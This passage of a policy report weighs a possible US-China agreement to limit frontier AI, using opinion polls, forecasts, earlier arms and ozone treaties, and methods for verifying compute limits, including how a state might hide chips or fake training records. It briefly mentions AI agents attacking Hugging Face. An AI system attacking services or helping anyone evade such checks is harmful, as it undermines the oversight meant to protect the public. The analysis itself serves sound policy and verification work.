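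Many Americans want both safer AI and a lead over China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, while 55% wanted American companies to slow down or stop. It would be hard to do both unless China slowed down as well. The Quinnipiac and CBS questions in the table were about American companies only, which corresponds to restraint alone in the models. A treaty would offer mutual restraint, and support for that could well be higher.

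Americans also seem to misjudge who is ahead. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of American adults from 22 to 28 June, three times as many people said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many were unsure. The comparisons described earlier put the United States ahead. A public that believes its country is losing may be less willing to accept a limit, as the trailing country is in the models.

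### Whom other countries trust

The best comparison outside the United States is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in the 24 countries other than the United States between January and April 2025. IT-Online lists separate surveys of 3,605 and 5,023 Americans. Pew asked whether people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively, and the table gives the result for the median country.

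| Regulator | Median share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

The EU's advantage does not come only from Europeans. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 54% trusted the EU in the nine member states surveyed, compared with 48% elsewhere. So the public in many countries has more confidence in the EU, which has the fewest frontier developers, than in the United States or China, whose consent a limit would need. A private bargain between Washington and Beijing might have trouble gaining acceptance abroad, even if it reduced the danger.

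Trust in one's own country to regulate AI was highest in India and lowest in Greece, according to Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports that India was also one of the countries where a majority trusted the United States. That fits India's decision to join Pax Silica, though the survey came first and may not have influenced it. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and most Europeans by phone, and some people may express more trust in their government in person. High trust at home could help or hinder a framework, because Indians might follow their government into one or see little need for it.

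Younger adults trusted China more than older adults did in 19 countries. If they keep that view, China's low rating may improve with time.

Pew did not survey people in China. Even a careful poll there would be hard to interpret, because people may hesitate to criticise a policy that party leaders have endorsed, or a pollster may avoid the question. Trust is also a poor measure of support for a treaty. Someone can trust the EU to regulate chatbots without wanting India or France to accept a ceiling on training. Pew's interviews took place more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

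### Why opinion may not move a government

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the September AP-NORC poll, but few thought either party was better at it. Voters who see no better alternative have no obvious way to punish the government at an election. But Democrats attacked Trump's resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign, so the parties may come to differ more clearly.

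AI safety also competes with other public concerns. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A government could respond to the second concern with subsidies or training, without restricting frontier development. Slightly less than half rated competition with China as highly important, yet Trump has made it his main argument against slowing down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, according to Hendrix.

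Polls measure what Americans want, so they are weak evidence against that argument, which is about what China will do. Public pressure might be more effective if it supported a specific offer to China, such as a limit that takes effect only when both countries can check it. In Beijing, where leaders do not face competitive elections, such pressure would have to work through officials and experts.

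### Forecasts of an agreement

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave a 9% chance in early June 2026 that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) has a condition that is easier to meet, because a treaty that only monitored AI development would count. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes the same question with slightly later forecasts. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is nearly identical, but requires only that both countries sign.

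| Event | Forecast made | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement to limit frontier development | June 2026 | 9% before 2029 |
| Both countries are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| The same | August 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Both countries sign such a treaty | January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |

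Signing is easier than becoming a party, which normally requires ratification and, in the United States, approval by two-thirds of the Senate. This could explain much of the gap between 35% and 19%. But only 19 people forecast the signing question, and the two forecasts were made half a year apart, so the gap may also reflect who took part and events in between.

In March 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of a halt with serious enforcement before 2034 at 23%. That looks too optimistic, because Metaculus users gave a 25% chance to any monitoring treaty by 2035, and a halt would require far more of governments. Very few people had traded on the Manifold question. Expert forecasts can rest on just as few people. At an AI policy workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an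 average of five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

All these forecasts predate the September talks, the November chip rule and Trump's promise of joint guardrails. An incident channel would probably not count as a limit on development, so the talks are a weak reason to raise the 9% forecast. They are a somewhat better reason to raise the odds of a treaty that only monitors AI, since the two governments have begun to discuss what they would tell each other.

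## What earlier treaties show

Rival governments have turned shared concern into binding limits before, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and, less completely, on nuclear weapons. They also banned biological weapons outright, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban it had helped to write. China and India mattered a great deal to the ozone agreement, and India still rejects the main nuclear treaty.

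### Ozone: limits, then money

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Two scientists warned of this in 1974, and governments took 13 years to agree on limits, as Pfluger recounts in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). In 1977 they adopted a plan for joint research. In 1985 they agreed on the Vienna Convention, which gave them a general duty to protect the ozone layer but set no targets. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a timetable for cutting CFCs.

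New evidence helped bring about the change. Between the Vienna and Montreal meetings, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica fell sharply each spring, leaving a hole that drifted north in summer. The Vienna Convention was still useful because it gave governments a secretariat and a place to negotiate once they wanted limits. The AI summits since Bletchley could serve the same purpose if a similar shock comes.

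China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. They used only a small share of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, but had 35% of its people and fast-growing demand. The protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to make their cuts. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil kept to that schedule, the expected growth in their use would have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level. Cuts elsewhere would then have achieved little, so China and India had a strong bargaining position. They argued that industrialised countries, which consumed 88% of CFCs with less than a quarter of the world's people, should pay for the change.

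In June 1990 the protocol's members met in London and agreed to much of this. They created a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, and required rich countries to transfer the best available substitutes. They also tightened the rules on trade with non-members, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. China and India both joined. Pfluger dates China's signature to the London meeting, but Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, shows that China announced its decision to join a year later.

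The bargain worked because each part dealt with a different reason for staying out. Rich countries had already accepted cuts themselves, so they were not demanding a sacrifice they refused to make. The trade restrictions threatened exporters in countries that did not join. The fund covered most of China's costs, and the technology reduced the danger of depending on foreign suppliers. Manufacturers such as Du Pont had called substitutes costly and unrealistic but developed them fairly quickly, and refrigerator buyers hardly noticed.

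China and India still saw the deal differently. China wanted to protect its exports, and its environment agency gained influence by managing the new money. In India, two-thirds of the users were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find. Indian critics also accused rich countries of "green imperialism", or using the environment to control poor ones. Despite its objections in principle, India joined, mainly because it wanted the aid and feared trade sanctions.

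Pfluger doubts that other treaties can repeat this success. The chemicals had cheap substitutes. Governments also wanted to eliminate the chemicals completely, so they did not have to divide a permitted amount among themselves.

### Nuclear weapons: a hotline and two classes of state

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban for years, and the crisis gave both governments a reason to finish.

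The test ban did not stop the arms race, because underground tests remained legal. Further agreements came slowly, according to a list of American arms agreements in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971 and their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, nearly nine years after the hotline. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in 2026 could therefore be useful for a long time without leading to a limit.

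The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only by renouncing nuclear weapons. China stayed out until 1992 even though the treaty favoured it. India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, and has never joined.

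India objects to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's (NPT) division of countries into nuclear and non-nuclear states, not to non-proliferation itself. Its foreign minister told parliament in 2000 that lasting agreements had to rest on "equality and non-discrimination" (Singh, *Indian Statement on the NPT*, 2000). He argued that the nuclear powers had promised to negotiate disarmament but had turned their special responsibility into a "permanent special right". In 2010 India's Ministry of External Affairs still called the NPT "a discriminatory treaty". Rediff (2014) reported that 164 countries voted at the UN that year to keep a call for all countries outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear states, with only India, Israel and North Korea voting against.

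Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But the treaty's promise of disarmament looks weak. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, the third NPT review conference in a row failed, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a dispute over Iran. Countries that accept lasting limits in exchange for the leading countries' promise to limit themselves later have good reason to ask for a deadline.

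### What a two-tier AI framework would meet in New Delhi

A two-tier AI framework would let a few countries keep building frontier models while the others promised not to. India would almost certainly reject one that made these groups permanent. In September 2026 its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly that countries should be free to create their own models in line with national priorities (IANS, *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*, 2026). Days earlier, he had told a meeting of developing countries that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026).

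Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI to nuclear power at the New Delhi summit because both can destroy or do good, according to The Business Times' *At an AI summit, India tries to find a way*. Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*, an opinion article, warns that if countries with the strongest models write the safety standards, other countries' access to their markets and technology could depend on meeting them. A compute limit set just below what American and Chinese companies already use, with exemptions for those companies, would confirm this fear. The 1967 cut-off similarly exempted countries that had already tested nuclear weapons from the ban on acquiring them.

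Different duties for different countries need not be a problem. The Montreal Protocol also had two tiers, but it gave developing countries more time and money, and after the transition every country had to give up the same chemicals. An AI framework on this model would put the same ceiling on American, Chinese and Indian developers and help India use models below it. India should find that easier to accept, especially because it has little frontier development to stop. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) consider wider adoption a more immediate concern for India than frontier development.

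India's support for equal restraint has never been seriously tested on nuclear weapons, because the nuclear powers have not offered to disarm. India may also dislike oversight that applies equally to all countries. In the autumn of 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for human control of AI, possibly through a global oversight body, but India, China and the United States did not sign, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express. India's reasons are unclear, so its failure to sign is only weak evidence of its position.

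An agreement could probably begin without India. India's refusal to join the NPT mattered because it built nuclear weapons, but it has no frontier AI developer comparable to those in the United States or China. Excluding India permanently would still be damaging. India was cut off from nuclear technology for three decades before a 2005 agreement with the United States began to end its isolation, according to the research group SSPC. Even after that agreement, China cited the NPT in resisting India's entry to a group of nuclear suppliers, Scroll.in reported. Indian officials may expect China to defend its privileges in an AI framework just as firmly.

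### Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. Britain's draft included on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union left them out of the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

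Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

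In October 1989 the director of a major research facility defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to end the programme, but President Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. Russia agreed that year to allow visits to military laboratories, but talks on how to carry them out failed in 1996. Three laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. The convention gave other governments no good way to detect the violation, or to end it once they knew about it.

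Inspections might also have helped by proving that the United States had stopped. After 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret American programme continued. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book co-written by Leitenberg, says this may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. In later testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not affect the decision to cheat. He is probably in the best position to judge, but a government that suspects its rival of cheating can use that suspicion to justify cheating too.

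Governments are still trying to repair the convention. Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001, and a new working group has its final session from 7 to 11 December 2026. Delegates had settled or nearly settled 93.5% of its draft report by August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Progress on inspections is more limited than that figure suggests, because the consensus CBW Events described in February was only for governments to create another working group on compliance and verification in 2027. An Italian ambassador warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" if the talks fail.

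The convention also promises members help with peaceful biology, but *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each state can interpret this duty for itself. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reports that some governments want easier access to materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to restrict transfers. This dispute closely resembles the one over AI chips.

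### Why high compliance can mislead

States keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without much enforcement. Some scholars conclude that violations mainly come from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events. These scholars recommend consultation, technical help and openness, with little or no punishment.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high, but argue that governments may keep their promises because they choose treaties that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one with fewer orchestra rehearsals than the other. She counts equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

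The political scientists measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, each country gains by secretly keeping higher tariffs, and the other can punish cheating by suspending the agreement. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of a two-round suspension is enough to deter cheating. A cut of about 37% requires the threat of permanent suspension, and no threat in the model can sustain a deeper cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Similarly, the prospect of dominance made restraint harder to sustain in the models of an AI race.

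Several famous treaties look shallow by this measure. The 1972 missile agreement froze the number of American launchers when the United States was building no new ones. A second agreement in 1979 would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

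Treaties with deeper limits have often needed penalties for violations. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which restricted warships, was unusually ambitious, and its members often broke it. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, even though ships are large and easy to see, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about.

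Treaties on oil pollution show how a better rule can improve compliance. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then agreed to require special ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. This is a reason to prefer AI rules that cover equipment inspectors can check, rather than conduct they can't observe.

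One reply to Downs and colleagues is that openness can deter cheating without formal penalties, because a state that expects to be caught has less to gain. Punishment can also start a cycle of retaliation that destroys the agreement. These are good arguments against automatic sanctions, but the Soviet case shows that getting caught may change little when a government is willing to deny everything.

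Another reply is that some deep treaties have worked without much enforcement. A nuclear treaty agreed at the end of the Cold War cut accountable warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can know how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. This makes their argument less discouraging, though a government cannot change prices or ideas on demand.

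A shallow agreement can also lead to a deeper one. The Vienna Convention required almost nothing, yet it led to a protocol that China and India joined against their original plans. Even if the protocol required little of its first signatories, it required much more of these two countries, which had expected to produce more CFCs. The criticism is strongest for texts like the New Delhi Declaration, which contains no specific duty, so even perfect compliance would prove nothing.

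Downs and colleagues also raise the possibility that governments have to choose between a deep agreement among a few states and a shallow one among many, though they do not claim to know whether this choice is unavoidable. If it is, an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could achieve more at first than another declaration with 92 signatories, as long as other countries could join later on fair terms.

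### Where AI fits

The table compares the treaties with a possible limit on frontier AI. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Case | Gain from cheating | Ease of detection | States that matter most | Visible harm | Payment to late developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Small once substitutes were cheap | Fairly easy for large factories, harder for small users | Industrial producers, then China and India | The ozone hole | A fund and new technology |
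| Partial Test Ban | Modest, because underground tests stayed legal | Fairly easy | Three at first | The Cuban crisis and radioactive fallout | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Moderate, because inspectors can count material | Five recognised nuclear powers and any state able to join them | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Civil nuclear technology |
| Biological weapons | Large in the eyes of Soviet leaders | Very hard | The United States and the Soviet Union at first | No recent disaster | A vague promise of help |
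| A limit on frontier AI | Possibly very large | Mixed | The United States and China for now | Serious incidents, but no catastrophe | Nothing agreed |

If a secret AI project could bring dominance, the gain from cheating could be larger than under any earlier treaty. AI also has great commercial value, and developers have no harmless substitute for a more capable model in the way that manufacturers had for CFCs.

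Violations of an AI treaty would be easier to detect than violations of a biological weapons treaty in one respect, because frontier training currently needs large data centres. But developers can copy or conceal a finished model, and outsiders cannot easily tell what a computer is being used for. Violations would therefore be harder to detect than a nuclear test but easier to detect than banned work in a biological laboratory. Detection would depend heavily on how much inspectors could examine inside data centres.

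The small number of leading states is the most favourable condition for an agreement. Two governments could restrain most frontier development today, just as three could begin the test ban. This may not last, because distillation and published weights help others catch up. China's position also resembles the one it held in 1963, when it refused to accept a test ban that would have kept it from catching up, a year before it exploded its first nuclear bomb.

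The harm from AI has been visible enough to start talks but not to produce limits. The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face alarmed experts and officials but did not frighten the public as the Cuban missile crisis did. Governments might act after a worse accident. Supporters of a framework could prepare a text in advance, since leaders may have little time to write one in a crisis.

Rewarding countries for joining a treaty is harder for AI than it was for ozone. A country that received a new refrigerant had less reason to make CFCs, but one that receives advanced chips becomes better able to build the models that a treaty would restrict. Nuclear exporters faced the same difficulty with civil reactors. Offering access to models that stay in the supplier's data centres would be safer, although the supplier could cut off that access. A fund with shared control might help. Developing countries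 found the ozone fund easier to accept because they had votes on how to spend its money.

### How far the comparison goes

These are only a few cases, and each had several causes. Money, trade threats, cheap substitutes and a frightening discovery all contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Nobody can rerun the negotiations without one of them, so we cannot tell which was essential.

Famous treaties are also a biased sample, because people remember successes and dramatic failures more than talks that slowly produce very little. The talks on computer security are less famous and perhaps a closer parallel to AI. According to The Indian Express, a group of UN experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. The next round ended in deadlock. A permanent UN body has since taken over the work, but more than 20 years after the first meeting,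 the norms are still not binding.

Governments built the nuclear weapons and most of the biological weapons in these cases, while private companies build most frontier AI. The ozone treaty is a better comparison in this one respect, because its negotiators also had to regulate private manufacturers. But Du Pont could sell a replacement for the product it gave up, whereas an AI company that stopped a training run might have nothing comparable to sell. The company could also warn its government that a foreign competitor would take its customers.

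AI also changes much faster than refrigerants or warships. The Montreal Protocol has a useful way to keep up with change, which is to let members tighten existing limits through "adjustments" that bind all of them without a new treaty. Adjustments adopted in November 1992 took effect the following September, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The London amendment, which covered new chemicals, took more than two years, from June 1990 to August 1992 (UK Foreign Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). Even ten months would be slow for AI, and governments may hesitate to let others tighten a limit on technology that their armed forces use.

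## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

Rivals could probably find each other's largest AI data centres today, but could not yet prove to each other what the chips inside were doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. They found a plausible way to counter every method of cheating they identified, but expect that cheats could get around the technical checks until engineers have built and tested much better equipment. Most of the team worked at RAND, and their working paper had not been peer reviewed.

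### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement could cap the computing power used to train a model, restrict research, ban certain uses, or bar developers from deploying a model before it passes safety tests. These rules differ greatly in how much an outsider can observe.

| Rule | What a rival can see from outside | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a compute threshold | Large data centres and their power supply | Whether the chips are training a model, and how large a one |
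| No use for certain military purposes | Sometimes the effects, after the use | Most of the activity, since a small model is often enough |
| No deployment without safety tests | Public products, which anyone can try | Secret or internal deployments, and whether developers tested the same model they released |
| No research into more efficient training | Publications and job changes | Work by a few people on ordinary computers |

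A limit on training is the easiest to check because frontier models need so many chips. But even a perfectly verified limit could fail to prevent harm if a model trained below the threshold proved dangerous.

Under any of the first three rules, governments would declare their large groups of chips and what they had used them for. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would then have to establish that the declarations were true, that the declared activities obeyed the rules, that the known data centres had done nothing else, and that no large data centres were hidden. A careful cheat would exploit whichever of these was hardest to check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching false declarations but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the chance of detecting such a cheat would be about 20%. In the earlier example of a race, the penalty would then have to exceed 5 to make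 mutual restraint possible.

### Ten thousand chips for ninety days

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations (simple calculations) a second. That is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Software never keeps chips fully busy, so assume 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

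An inspector who knew only the number of chips, their speed and the dates could calculate the most operations the chips could have done, which is 7.8 × 10^25 at 100% utilisation. If the agreement allowed 10^26, the inspector could clear the site without seeing any software. If it allowed 10^25, the company could reach the limit in 29 days, and the inspector would have to find out what the chips had been used for.

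The upper limit also depends on the type of chip and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here. Using 8-bit numbers would raise the limit to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so a chip count would no longer be enough to show that the site complies, even under the looser rule.

Electricity records can narrow the estimate. If each chip and its share of the cooling used 1 kilowatt, the site would draw about 10 megawatts when busy. If it drew almost no power for sixty days, the company could have done at most a third of the possible work. But a company using a steady 10 megawatts could be training one large model or ten small ones, answering customers' questions, or forecasting the weather. Baker and colleagues think power measurements may distinguish training from deployment but are too coarse to show whether a particular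 model complied with the rules.

Small errors in accounting for chip use become serious when a country has many chips. If a country declared a million chips and inspectors could not account for 1% of their use, the unexplained use would be equivalent to running a 10,000-chip project.

### Finding the chips

The table gives the main methods of verification and their state in 2025. Where it gives no figure, the cost is a judgment.

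| Method | Readiness | Cost | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold | Mostly staff and record-keeping | The size and location of a country's computing fleet |
| Satellite images and power data | Already available to major powers | Low for countries with satellites | Little that a rival cannot already see |
| On-site inspection | Feasible now, if governments allow it | Permanent staff at many sites | Equipment and layout, and possibly models and code |
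| Devices attached to chips | Largely undeveloped | Up to one device per chip, so possibly millions | Data passing between chips |
| Security features inside chips | Available, but probably not secure enough | $120 billion to replace 4 million chips at $30,000 each | Models, data and code, if the security fails |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready | Relatively low | Anything else the employees know |

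A chip register would record the owner and location of each chip from the factory until its destruction. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). China is building its own supply chain, so a register would also need access to Chinese factories.

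Taiwan's status creates a diplomatic problem, since China claims the island and would not want to treat it as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a useful precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

Inspectors would have to trace older chips through sales records, customs data and interviews with the technicians who installed them. A government that wanted to keep some chips off the register could deliberately do this tracing badly. The danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the world's total, so the problem would remain even after new production had far outgrown the old stock.

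Satellites are most useful for finding the largest sites, whose size and power supply are conspicuous. Scher and colleagues say data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The company in the example is therefore near the lower end of what a rival could confidently detect from a distance. Even if the rival found the site, it would not learn how much of the 3 × 10^25 operations had gone into one model.

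### Seeing what the chips do

Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. This is encouraging for governments willing to grant that access, but hard for rivals to accept, because they must let foreign inspectors see more when they can rely less on technology.

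Nuclear inspectors already work under similar constraints. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and host countries escort its inspectors. A camera can show that nobody has removed a chip, but it can't show what the chip is calculating.

To check a company's account of how it trained a model, inspectors could ask for its code, data and intermediate versions of the model, then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training. If the results roughly matched, the account would be more credible. If the company had faked 5% of the record, inspectors who repeated 60 random segments would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. They would still have to recognise it as fake, and Baker and colleagues regard the tests for this as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors also could not rule out undeclared work by repeating part of the declared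 work.

Devices attached to the chips could help detect undeclared work. Some would record a sample of the data passing between chips, while others would measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If the declared training should have taken 60 days but the chips were busy for 90, inspectors would have a reason to ask about the other 30. The sensors could be simple, but nobody has fully worked out how to infer a chip's calculations from their readings. The most thorough recorders would require manufacturers to redesign equipment around the chips.

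The company would reasonably fear that the inspectors' devices were there to steal its model. One solution is a sealed computing room that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies the computers and protects them from tampering, while the inspected country controls every connection to the outside. Models and data go in, and only a short answer comes out, perhaps "compliant" or "not compliant". Both governments could build such rooms without inventing new chips, though they would have to trust the programs that produced the answer.

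Chips could also keep signed records of their work. Many already have relevant security features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. These features would give inspectors the most detailed view of that work, but their security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip. A government with an intelligence service and physical possession of the chips would be a much more dangerous opponent, and it might also have designed or manufactured them.

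Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions of such features would take two to five years to develop, with weaker ones possible within months. Little money has gone into the problem. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group. A frontier model costs far more than that, so slow progress so far is weak evidence that the technology cannot work.

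### Employees who might talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report, and asylum if their government retaliated. Employees could also look at some of their employer's declarations and say whether they were true. To protect secrets, inspectors would ask only about a narrow list of agreed subjects.

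A large project gives inspectors many possible sources. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If a government could run the secret part of the project with 20 carefully chosen people, that chance would fall to 18%. The size of the group clearly matters, although the real chances are unknown and people who work together are unlikely to decide independently.

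The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its size, so relying on insiders alone to expose a secret project would be risky. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs, leaving fewer who could reveal it. But an employee who feared that the project could kill everyone would have a stronger reason to speak than most people who discover that their employer is breaking the law.

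Whistleblowers also strengthen the technical checks. A government that wanted to alter chips or falsify sensor readings would need engineers to do it, and any of them could report it.

### The MIRI proposal

The agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in November 2025 shows what very strict limits would require. MIRI, an American organisation, considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. The draft would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades.

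The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than some well-known models of 2025 used, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. The company in the example would exceed the limit thirtyfold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Existing models could stay in use, but with no more than 10^23 operations of further training.

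Under the proposal, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. By the proposal's estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The limit on unmonitored chips is therefore meant to work together with the limit on training.

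The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. It would set policy, and each member could veto its decisions. A technical body would run the register, coordinate inspections and adjust the thresholds. In an emergency it could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Such a change would take effect much faster than adjustments under the Montreal Protocol.

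Because better methods can replace computing power, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. This is more feasible than it might seem because the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, but developing a new method may take only a few people and an ordinary computer.

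Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it, even if the project was in a country outside the agreement. Members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or destroying its large groups of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not currently want any of this, so they also describe a gradual route. It begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, which could include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other essential services. Exchanges of information would follow, then binding limits. Dario Amodei took a plan with a similar order to the Security Council, though his did not end in a ban.

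### Arguments over the proposal

The MIRI draft relies on the two strongest AI powers, the United States and China, for enforcement because there is no world authority to do it. This could work against most other countries, but probably not against either of these two. The Council has to agree unanimously to inspect a suspected secret site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, even though these are the inspections governments would most want. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country could still use its intelligence services.

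The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe. A government whose data centres had just been bombed would be under enormous pressure to respond, particularly if it thought the evidence was wrong. False alarms, which weakened deterrence by sabotage in the formal models, are a danger here too. Scher and colleagues reply that states may attack in such circumstances whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that clear rules would at least limit when and how they do.

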